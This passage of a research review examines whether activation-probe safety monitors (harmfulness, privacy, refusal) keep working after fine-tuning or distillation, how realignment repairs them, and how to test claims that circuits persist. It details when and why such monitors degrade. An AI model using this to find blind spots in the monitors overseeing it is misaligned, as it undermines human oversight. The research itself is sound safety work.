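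The comparison in which QLoRA looks worst isn't matched, because the only QLoRA adapter was a safety adapter, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also compares the two kinds of adapter when both are trained on the same refusal data. There, QLoRA was not consistently worse. On Qwen2.5-7B, standard probes lost 0.048 and 0.058 of AUC after two sizes of QLoRA training, and 0.081 and 0.051 after LoRA.

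The differences between monitors were even larger than those between kinds of adapter.

| Monitor | Median AUC before the update | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

A third of each monitor's cells involve quantization, which rarely did harm. Among the fine-tuning cells, the rate of big drops must have been at least 82% for the privacy monitor and at most 12% for the refusal-compliance monitor.

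Duan suggests that personal details may lie along minor directions that training easily displaces, and notes that some of the adapters directly retrained how the models handle such details. Direct retraining can't be the whole explanation, because the safety adapters retrained refusal and the refusal-compliance probes were still the most stable.

### Information that survives in a different direction

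To test whether the updated models had lost the information or only moved it, Duan trained new probes on them in 42 cells and measured how much of the lost AUC these probes recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{retrained}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}$$

If a probe's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and a new probe reaches 0.94, the recovery is 0.9. The median recovery was 0.981, so the updated activations still separated the two classes almost as well as before.

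Retraining a probe doesn't always restore its score so fully. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered only about half the loss.

A retrained probe might also succeed by using a different cue from the old one. Duan's repair method provides better evidence on this point because it keeps the old probe:

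1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, and store both sets of activations at the monitored layer.
2. Fit a map $A$ that turns each new activation into approximately the old one.
3. For each new prompt $x$, apply the map to the new model's activation $\phi'(x)$ and give the result to the frozen probe $h$, so that the score is $h(A\phi'(x))$.

The map is fitted to pairs of activations and uses no labels, so it can't learn a new way to recognise harmful requests. Chen, Merullo and colleagues, whose maps can transfer SAE weights between models, also tested one on probes. They used it to apply a probe trained on Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m, where it was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160m itself.

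Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that needed it. Recovering half of the lost AUC counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but the actual recoveries were much larger. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Two controls, a random rotation and a map fitted to mismatched pairs of activations, made the probes much worse.

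A realigned probe may still need a new threshold. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of realignment map in 27 cases where AUC had stayed high without repair. The old threshold was meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts. After realignment by ridge regression, the actual rate differed from 1% by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, it differed by that much in 13 cases.

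An experiment by Bakker and Louizos suggests that a rotation of the whole activation space only partly explains why probes do worse after a model is updated. They describe each prompt by its angles to a fixed set of other prompts, called anchors, and train probes on those angles. If an update rotated every activation in the same way, the angles would not change as long as the new model processed both the prompts and the anchors. On Qwen2.5-7B, reprocessing the anchors with the new model roughly halved the losses of single-layer anchored probes. In the worst case, the loss fell from 0.130 to 0.067.

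Anchored probes that combined six layers were much more stable, losing at most 0.012 on this model, compared with 0.048 to 0.081 for standard probes. Most of the benefit seems to come from combining layers, since one-layer anchored probes did worse than standard ones. The comparison doesn't include a standard probe trained on all six layers, which would test this.

### Predicting which probes will fail

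Duan also trained models to predict how much AUC a probe would lose, using only information available before anyone tests the probe on the updated model. The inputs included the kind of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the original activations. The baseline predicted the average loss of similar cells. To simulate an unfamiliar case, Duan left out one update, monitor or model during training and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes.

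| Left out of training | Best baseline | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Simple averages provide most of the predictive accuracy. The learned predictor helps most with an unfamiliar family of updates and least with an unfamiliar model, although the evidence on unfamiliar models is limited because only two models were tested. The predictions are good enough to decide which probes to check first, but not to replace the checks. A company can make these predictions only after measuring the losses from earlier updates.

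### Probes that survive a rotation

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples produced with its reasoning model R1.

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt excluded from its training data.

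To measure how far the representation had moved, Tsatsos computed a "safety direction" in each model by subtracting the average activation on safe prompts from the average on unsafe ones. The table gives the angle between the base model's direction and each successor's, followed by the change in the frozen probe's AUC.

| Base model | AUC on base model | Distilled successor | Instruction-tuned successor |
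|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9°, −0.003 | 33.6°, −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1°, −0.011 | 24.2°, +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2°, +0.003 | 17.4°, +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5°, +0.010 | 17.1°, +0.006 |

On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that Tsatsos never used for training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The probes clearly didn't collapse, but small losses remain possible, because the uncertainty interval for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to a loss of 0.045.

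Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated them by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

### Why a 30-degree rotation costs so little

Suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves with the same spread, and let $d$ be the distance between their averages divided by that spread. Then

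$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two classes form round clouds in activation space and the line between their centres rotates by an angle $\theta$ away from the probe's direction, the distance that the probe measures shrinks by a factor of $\cos\theta$. The spread stays the same because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction.

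A rotation of 30 degrees therefore leaves $\cos 30° = 0.87$ of the separation. For a probe with an AUC of 0.93, $d$ falls from 2.09 to 1.81 and AUC falls to 0.90. Even by this calculation, the loss is too small to count as one of Duan's big drops.

Tsatsos measured the loss by comparing the separation that the frozen probe found in each distilled model with the separation found by a probe trained on that model. The frozen probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation, more than the 0.82 to 0.86 predicted from the angles.

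One likely reason is that real activations don't vary equally in every direction. A probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector, so some rotations don't affect it. Suppose a probe uses only the first of two coordinates. In the base model, the centres of the two classes differ by (2, 0), and in the successor they differ by (2, 1.15). The safety direction has rotated by 30 degrees, but the frozen probe still measures a distance of 2 between the centres.

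A new probe could also use the second coordinate. If prompts of the same class have a spread of 1 along both coordinates, the new probe achieves a separation of 2.31, and the frozen probe achieves 87% of that. If the spread along the second coordinate is 3 instead, that coordinate is too noisy to help much, so the new probe achieves only 2.04, and the frozen probe achieves 98% of that.

But the evidence that the probes beat the prediction is weak. Four distilled models are a small sample, and the uncertainty for each is at least 0.10. On the instruction-tuned models, the probes scored above the prediction in two cases and below it in two.

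AUC also held up because the classes were easier to separate in the successors. In all eight, a newly trained probe did better than the base model's probe had done on the base model. This can hide a poorer fit. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B, the frozen probe captured only 88% of the available separation, yet its AUC rose from 0.899 to 0.926, compared with 0.951 for a new probe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar improvement in OLMo-3, where probes that detect whether statements are true made fewer errors after post-training, however many labelled examples they were trained on.

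### Why the two studies disagree

The results disagree less when we compare them on the same task. Tsatsos used XSTest, and so did Duan for the refusal-compliance monitor, which was the stable one.

That monitor's AUC was also harder to reduce. Under the round-cloud formula, a probe that starts at an AUC of 0.993 has to rotate about 50 degrees to lose 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848, like the privacy monitor, has to rotate only 36 degrees. Some of the difference between Duan's monitors may therefore come from their starting AUC rather than from how far their directions moved.

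But XSTest probes aren't always stable. Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's design on XSTest, using the same six layers. After refusal training, the average losses were 0.080 to 0.098 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.048 to 0.081 on Qwen2.5-7B. Duan also used Qwen2.5-7B, so the dataset and model can't fully explain why Duan's XSTest probes were so stable. The refusal data used for fine-tuning may also have contributed.

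The studies also differ in several other ways. In a third study, Shire and Kim tested harmfulness probes on 16 public model updates and found almost no change in AUC.

| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Chat | Base | Base or chat |
| Further training | Small adapters | Distillation or instruction tuning | Developers' own releases |
| What the probe reads | Last token | Average of the last 8 tokens | Average of all the prompt's tokens |
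| Prompt format | Chat | Raw text | Raw text or chat |
| Change in AUC | Median of −0.037 after LoRA | −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest | At most 0.006 either way |

**Token position.** The last token of a chat-formatted prompt comes just before the model's answer, so its activations may depend heavily on how the model is about to respond. Fine-tuning changes those responses. An average over several tokens contains more information about the prompt, which stays the same. For one update of OLMo-2, Shire and Kim found that AUC changed by +0.003 when the probe averaged over tokens and by −0.048 when it used only the last one. This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, but they also selected a new layer and regularisation strength for the last-position probe, so the comparison doesn't isolate position. Duan found larger losses for probes that read the response (−0.082) than for those that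 read the prompt (−0.030), which also suggests position matters.

Tsatsos gave chat models raw text instead of the chat format people normally use with them. Some changes from instruction tuning might appear only when the prompt has that format. None of these studies varied the format while holding everything else fixed.

The content of the training data may matter more than the amount. Distillation used far more data than Duan's adapters and did less harm, so the amount of training can't explain the results. Shire and Kim trained adapters on Mistral-7B and found that safety data disturbed the frozen threshold five to seven times as much as general instructions did, with the greatest disturbance after 25 steps. Yet the median loss of AUC across these adapters was only about 0.009, much less than in Duan's experiment, and Shire and Kim say they can't explain the gap.

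Training probes on a base model doesn't seem to be an advantage either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions at several stages of OLMo's training. The directions from the post-trained versions had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 with the base model's direction in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion one. We would therefore expect transfer to be harder for Tsatsos's probes.

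**Choice of layer.** Tsatsos used the layer where the base model separated the classes best, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers. This difference probably explains little, because Tsatsos also tried a simpler reader based on the safety direction at every layer, and its largest average loss was 0.030.

**Monitored concept.** Duan's most fragile monitor detected personal information, and Tsatsos tested nothing comparable. We don't know whether a privacy probe would survive distillation.

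Token position and the monitored concept seem the most promising explanations, but neither has been cleanly tested. Running Duan's adapters with both ways of reading the prompt, and running the privacy probe on Tsatsos's distilled models, would test them directly.

### A stable reading of the wrong thing

A probe can persist across successors even if it never measured what its owner intended. Suppose a probe meant to block dangerous requests responds to alarming language instead. If every successor represents alarming language in the same way, the probe will pass every test of persistence and still block harmless requests that sound dangerous.

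To check for this, Tsatsos trained a classifier that saw only the text, as counts of short character sequences. If such a classifier matches a probe, the probe may be detecting little more than vocabulary. On XSTest, the best text classifier had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe beat the text classifier by only 0.03.

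The probes' mistakes on OR-Bench were revealing. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged:

- 59% to 81% of toxic prompts,
- 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful,
- 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions.

The probes therefore respond partly to how harmful a request sounds. Testing them only on toxic prompts and ordinary instructions would have hidden this, since they separated those two groups with an AUC of at least 0.944. The labels come from the benchmark's own imperfect moderation process, so some of the "harmless" prompts may deserve to be flagged.

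On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, even though AUC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042. Shire and Kim found the opposite error in an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the probe caught 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%, although its AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

Adjusting the threshold can correct an overall shift in scores, but it can't make a probe distinguish harmful requests from those that only sound harmful. Realignment can't either, because it restores the old probe's scores along with its mistakes.

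## How should a claim of persistence be tested?

Llama-7B tracks the contents of seven boxes with a circuit of 72 attention heads, which Prakash and colleagues identified. Suppose a team wants to claim that this circuit still governs the behaviour in a fine-tuned version, such as Vicuna-7B (trained on conversations) or Goat-7B (trained on arithmetic). The team could test the claim in eight steps:

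1. State which sense of persistence is claimed.
2. Choose environments that would expose rival explanations.
3. Measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
4. Fix the thresholds.
5. Run the old circuit, unaltered, in the fine-tuned model.
6. Search for the circuit again from scratch.
7. Exchange activations between the two models.
8. Check the conclusion in an environment kept back until the end.

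The team should finish the first four steps before comparing the two models.

### State the claim and its assumptions

"The circuit persists" could refer to the heads, their roles, the directions they use or the size of their effects. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging circuit claims, labels claims by what they are about. For example, "implementational" claims are about components, "algorithmic" claims about operations, and "transportable" claims about what survives a change of model. Here, the team claims that the 72 heads are enough to reproduce the fine-tuned model's answers and that they still work by passing on the box's position in the list.

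Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers should also state what has to be true for their evidence to support a causal claim. They ask for five things:

- The abstract says whether the claim is about causes or only associations.
- It names the strategy for identifying the cause.
- The main text lists the assumptions, with reasons to believe each one.
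- For each core assumption, the paper tests it, shows how the results would change without it, or says what finding would count against it.
- The paper discusses how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Activation patching relies on three assumptions: the circuit contains every causal path, patching doesn't activate dormant paths, and the score captures the behaviour of interest. The first is doubtful in the box example, because FLoat-7B, another version trained on arithmetic, still answered correctly about half the time without its value fetchers. The team should therefore claim that the 72 heads are sufficient, not that they are the only path to the answer.

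Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section dedicated to such assumptions, though six discussed them partially. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without explaining how the score supports it. A second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but this adds little evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (their agreement score was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

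An example in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) supports disclosure independently of these counts. Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, and a third found that both were partly right but that their methods prevented direct comparison.

Authors might fill such sections with boilerplate, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Naming a specific result that would refute each assumption makes boilerplate harder to write.

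### Choose prompts that could prove the claim wrong

An environment is informative if the claim and a rival explanation predict different results in it. The original box prompts already rule out one rival explanation, that the model copies earlier text without tracking any boxes. They list the contents as "The apple is in Box F" but end with "Box F contains the". If both parts had the same word order, the model could find the earlier phrase and repeat the word that followed it.

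The team could add environments that test other rivals:

| Environment | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | None, since this is the baseline |
| An irrelevant sentence between two boxes | The heads track distance in words, not the order of the boxes |
| Ten boxes instead of seven | The heads work only for lists of the original length |
| Boxes that contain numbers | Training on arithmetic created a separate route for numbers |
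| People and what they are carrying (held back) | The circuit works only for boxes |

The team should run both models in every environment. If the circuit fails on numbers in Llama-7B too, fine-tuning didn't cause the failure.

### Measure the noise and set a margin

The team measures the noise in the search by repeating it on each model with fresh prompts and the same settings. A fixed overlap threshold can't replace these repeats. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Choose an Instrument* treats a Jaccard index of at least 0.5 between circuits found by different methods as strong convergence. But the interchangeable circuits that Makou and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4b scored below 0.5, and circuits for unrelated tasks can exceed it because they share most of their MLPs.

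For the old circuit, the team runs the full fine-tuned model on each prompt, then runs it again with every head outside the circuit fixed at its average output. It records the probability of the correct object both times and subtracts the second from the first. The team also needs a margin, the largest average difference it would accept as unimportant. Here the margin is 0.05, and it applies in both directions because a circuit that does much better than the model is also a poor explanation.

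The margin should depend on what the result is for. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives an example from physiology. If a muscle's pH would have to fall by about 0.3 to explain its loss of force, researchers could set a margin of 0.1. A change smaller than 0.1 would count against acidity as the explanation.

Another approach is to base the margin on measurement noise. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe using a margin of 0.03, twice a tolerance of 0.015 measured in its own data. This prevents researchers from setting a margin smaller than their measurements can resolve, but it also allows a wider margin when the measurements are noisier. It seems better to set the margin by how large a difference would matter in practice, and use the noise to decide how many prompts to test.

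Researchers who choose a margin after seeing the results can pick one that the results satisfy. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, added a margin of 7 percentage points at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results were known, and labelled that analysis exploratory. Many claims don't include a margin at all. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

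### Why finding no change is not enough

A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true difference were zero. A non-significant result can't by itself show stability, because the difference may be negligible or the test may have used too few prompts to detect a larger one.

Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and checks whether the data rule this out. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests the hypothesis that the true difference is 0.05 or more, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is −0.05 or less. If the team can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, it can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05.

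For an average difference $\bar d$ over $n$ prompts, with standard deviation $s$, the interval is approximately

$$\bar d \pm 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

If $s$ is 0.3, the results could look like this:

| Prompts | Average difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 | Undetermined |
| 400 | 0.02 | −0.005 to 0.045 | Equivalent |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.075 to 0.125 | Not equivalent |
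| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.015 to 0.025 | Equivalent, although the difference is not zero |

The first two rows have the same average, and an ordinary test would find no significant difference in either. With 100 prompts, the circuit could still be missing 0.07 of the probability, more than the team will accept, but the data from 400 prompts rule this out.

The team can calculate in advance how many prompts it needs. The formula in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) shows that about 309 prompts give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within a margin of 0.05 if the true difference is zero. If the true difference is 0.02, the team needs about 620 prompts for the same chance, because the difference is closer to the margin. If the true difference is zero but the margin is halved to 0.025, the number needed quadruples to about 1,230.

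The team can also report the smallest margin that its data would satisfy, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for models' reports about their own computation. In the table, that margin is about 0.07 with 100 prompts and 0.045 with 400. Readers can then compare it with the margin that matters to them.

The published averages for Vicuna-7B aren't enough to determine whether the circuit passes, because they don't include how often the circuit and the full model disagreed. On 500 prompts, the circuit's accuracy was 0.02 below the full model's. If the two disagreed on 10% of prompts, the 90% interval for this difference would be about −0.003 to 0.043, and the circuit would pass. If they disagreed on 25%, the interval would be about −0.017 to 0.057, and the result would be undetermined.

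### What a narrow interval can hide

An average difference close to zero can hide large differences on individual prompts. If the circuit gave the right object 0.3 more probability than the full model on half the prompts and 0.3 less on the rest, the average difference would be zero and the standard deviation 0.3. With 400 prompts, the circuit would pass easily even though it was off by 0.3 on every prompt.

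Singh found this kind of cancellation in two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Their accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but the first version alone solved 9.1% of the problems, and the second alone solved 8.5%. Singh calculates that establishing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. This is probably too low. When the true difference is zero, the measured difference can fall outside the margin in either direction, but Singh's formula accounts for only one. With 2,730 problems, the chance of establishing equivalence would therefore be 60%, not the intended 80%. Lakens's formula gives about 3,780 problems.

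The interval is also too narrow if the prompts resemble one another. Suppose the 400 prompts come from 20 templates of 20 prompts each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The 400 prompts then contain about as much information as 138 independent ones. The interval widens to about −0.02 to 0.06, and the circuit no longer passes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* resamples related prompts in groups when it calculates its intervals.

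Researchers can also produce a false pass by checking the interval repeatedly and stopping once it looks good. Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid no matter how often someone checks them. One version works like a series of bets against each possible value of the true average. When the winnings against a value reach 20 times the original stake, the researcher rejects that value. If the value were correct, the chance of the winnings ever getting that high would be at most 5%.

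This protection can require few samples. Asiaee restored the activations of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on corrupted indirect-object prompts, and needed 102 samples to establish that this recovered at least 90% of the normal behaviour. A simpler method that doesn't account for the low variance of the results needed 1,875.

### Run the old circuit and search again

The old circuit passes in an environment if the interval lies inside the margin, and fails if the interval lies entirely outside it. Otherwise the team needs more prompts. The team can claim persistence in all five environments only if the circuit passes in each one. This doesn't require a stricter significance level, but it does require more prompts, because an 80% chance of passing in each environment gives only a 33% chance of passing in all five. About 480 prompts per environment would raise the chance of passing in all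 five to 80% if the true differences are zero.

The team then searches for a circuit in the fine-tuned model, using the same method and settings as for the original model. The new circuit counts as different if it overlaps with the old one clearly less than circuits from repeated searches on a single model overlap with each other.

| Old circuit | New search | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
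| Passes | Same | The heads persist, though their roles may have changed | Exchange activations to check the roles |
| Passes | Different | Several circuits can do the task, or training added another route | Ablate the old circuit in both models and compare the damage with that from random heads |
| Fails | Same | The heads still matter but take different inputs, or the model also uses many small contributions that the search misses | Compare connections, and feed both versions of each head the same stored inputs |
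| Fails | Different | Training replaced the mechanism or moved its roles to other heads | Identify the heads by role and test the new circuit |

Goat-7B shows why the last row isn't proof of a new mechanism. The old circuit's accuracy was 9 percentage points below the full model's, so it can't pass with a margin of 0.05. The circuit from the new search overlaps the old one by only about 0.28, but the difference in size alone limits the overlap to at most 0.41, and the new search started with more candidates. Only searches with matching settings could show whether the circuits really differ. Even if they do, the original heads kept their roles in Goat-7B, so fine-tuning probably extended the mechanism instead of replacing it.

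### Exchange activations

*Weight Patching* (2026) swaps activations between two models on the same prompt, as Prakash and colleagues did. It tests whether a component's activation from a specialised model is enough to restore the specialised behaviour in the base model.

Exchanging activations between two models on the same prompt is less useful for showing that nothing has changed. If the output stays the same, the activations may be interchangeable, or the component may not affect the output. A better test uses activations from a different prompt, chosen so that the answer should change in a predictable way. For example, the team could run Llama-7B on a prompt that asks about the third box, then insert the activations of its position transmitter heads into Goat-7B while Goat-7B answers a question about the first box. If the heads still carry position in the same way, Goat-7B should name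 the third object in its own list.

The team should exchange each group of heads separately. In Asiaee's experiment, restoring only three name mover heads recovered 96.4% of the behaviour, while restoring all 13 heads recovered 97.2%. The name movers' output already contains the answer, so restoring the whole circuit is a weak test of the earlier heads.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares its exchanges with two controls. One patches the same number of heads from outside the circuit, and the other takes activations from a prompt with the same rule but different words. The paper attributes an effect to the circuit only if it is larger than the effect of both controls. The second control would have a different purpose in the box example. A position signal shouldn't depend on the objects, so activations from a prompt with different objects should work just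 as well.

A failed exchange could mean that the position signal now lies along a different direction. The team can then fit a map between the two models' activations, as in probe realignment, and repeat the exchange on held-out prompts.

### Keep one environment for the end

The last step, after the team has finalized every choice, is to test the circuit on examples about people and what they are carrying. If the circuit fails and the team adjusts it, they need a new environment for a fair final test.

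Testing a circuit on held-out prompts from the same dataset is a weaker check. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) uses separate sets of prompts to rank a circuit's parts, remove some of them and verify the circuit that remains. This prevents the circuit from being tailored to the verification prompts, but all three sets come from the same dataset, so passing doesn't show that the circuit works on a new kind of prompt.

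In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud combines advance predictions, interventions and a final transfer test in a method called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Bugaud tried it on Elman networks, simple recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The proposed mechanism involved dimensions of the hidden state that don't vary with the input.

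- **Predict.** The researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism and registers the test before generating the test data. On 300 new networks, the prediction had an AUC of 0.97. At the registered threshold, 97.8% of its positive predictions were correct, and it found 92.0% of the true cases.
- **Intervene.** The researcher alters weights or holds activations fixed, with controls and at several strengths. Altering the weights of the proposed mechanism broke it in all 393 cases.
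- **Validate.** The researcher tests the claim outside the original conditions without adjusting any settings. It held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale.

The method can also reject claims, since 13 of the 15 hypotheses that Bugaud considered failed their registered thresholds.

These results show that the procedure can work for small networks, but they are weak evidence that it would work as well for language models. Bugaud could test a prediction on hundreds of new networks, whereas a company usually has one large model and a few fine-tuned versions. The final stage also changed the scale but not the training.

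A team could partly adapt the method by fine-tuning the base model several times with small adapters. The team would study the first version, register a prediction, and test it on the others. If the prediction held in all ten of ten independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. If it held in all 160 of 160 independent cases, that upper limit would fall to about 2%.

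### Cost

Testing the old circuit takes much less compute than searching for a circuit again. Testing it in two models on 480 prompts in each of five environments, with one full run and one circuit-only run per prompt, takes 9,600 runs. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads, so patching each one separately on the 300 prompts that Prakash and colleagues used takes about 307,000 runs for the first stage of the search alone. Gradient-based approximations are much faster but noisier. The team can store each prompt's scores and resample them to estimate the noise in the first stage without running the model again.

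Incompatible software adds to the work of testing. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding, evaluating and using circuits, reports that researchers have had to combine code from separate projects with incompatible formats.

The full procedure is therefore best kept for claims that someone will rely on. Running an old circuit is enough to check whether it still reproduces the model's answers, but a company that plans to edit the model based on the explanation also needs the exchanges, because the edit depends on what each head does.

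### Prompts that nobody has tested

No finite set of environments can cover everything users will write, so testing cannot establish that a circuit will always govern a behaviour. It can still support a narrower claim.

If the team draws 300 prompts at random from real use and the circuit fails on none of them, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such prompts is below 1%. This result doesn't cover prompts that become common later, so the team has to draw new samples as use changes.

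Random samples are also poor at finding rare failures. With Asiaee's method, researchers can choose some interventions where failures seem likely, then give them less weight so that the average still describes the original distribution. This helps to find failures, but it can take more samples to confirm a good explanation. In one image-classification experiment, confirmation took 131 samples instead of 64.

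Testing a circuit in environments that separate rival explanations can support predictions about untested prompts. If the circuit still works after the team inserts an irrelevant sentence, the team has some reason to expect that other insertions won't matter either. But the team can only test the explanations it has thought of, and the circuit could depend on an overlooked cue that is present in all five environments.

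The team can also check individual prompts during use. Huang and colleagues predicted a model's mistakes using counterfactual simulation, which tests whether the causal variable from a new prompt still has its usual effect when inserted into familiar prompts. A company could treat prompts that fail this test as outside the explanation's range, even if it hadn't foreseen them.

Attackers look for the prompts on which a mechanism fails, so a low failure rate in ordinary use gives little protection against them. If a claim has to hold under attack, testers also need to search for prompts that make the mechanism fail.
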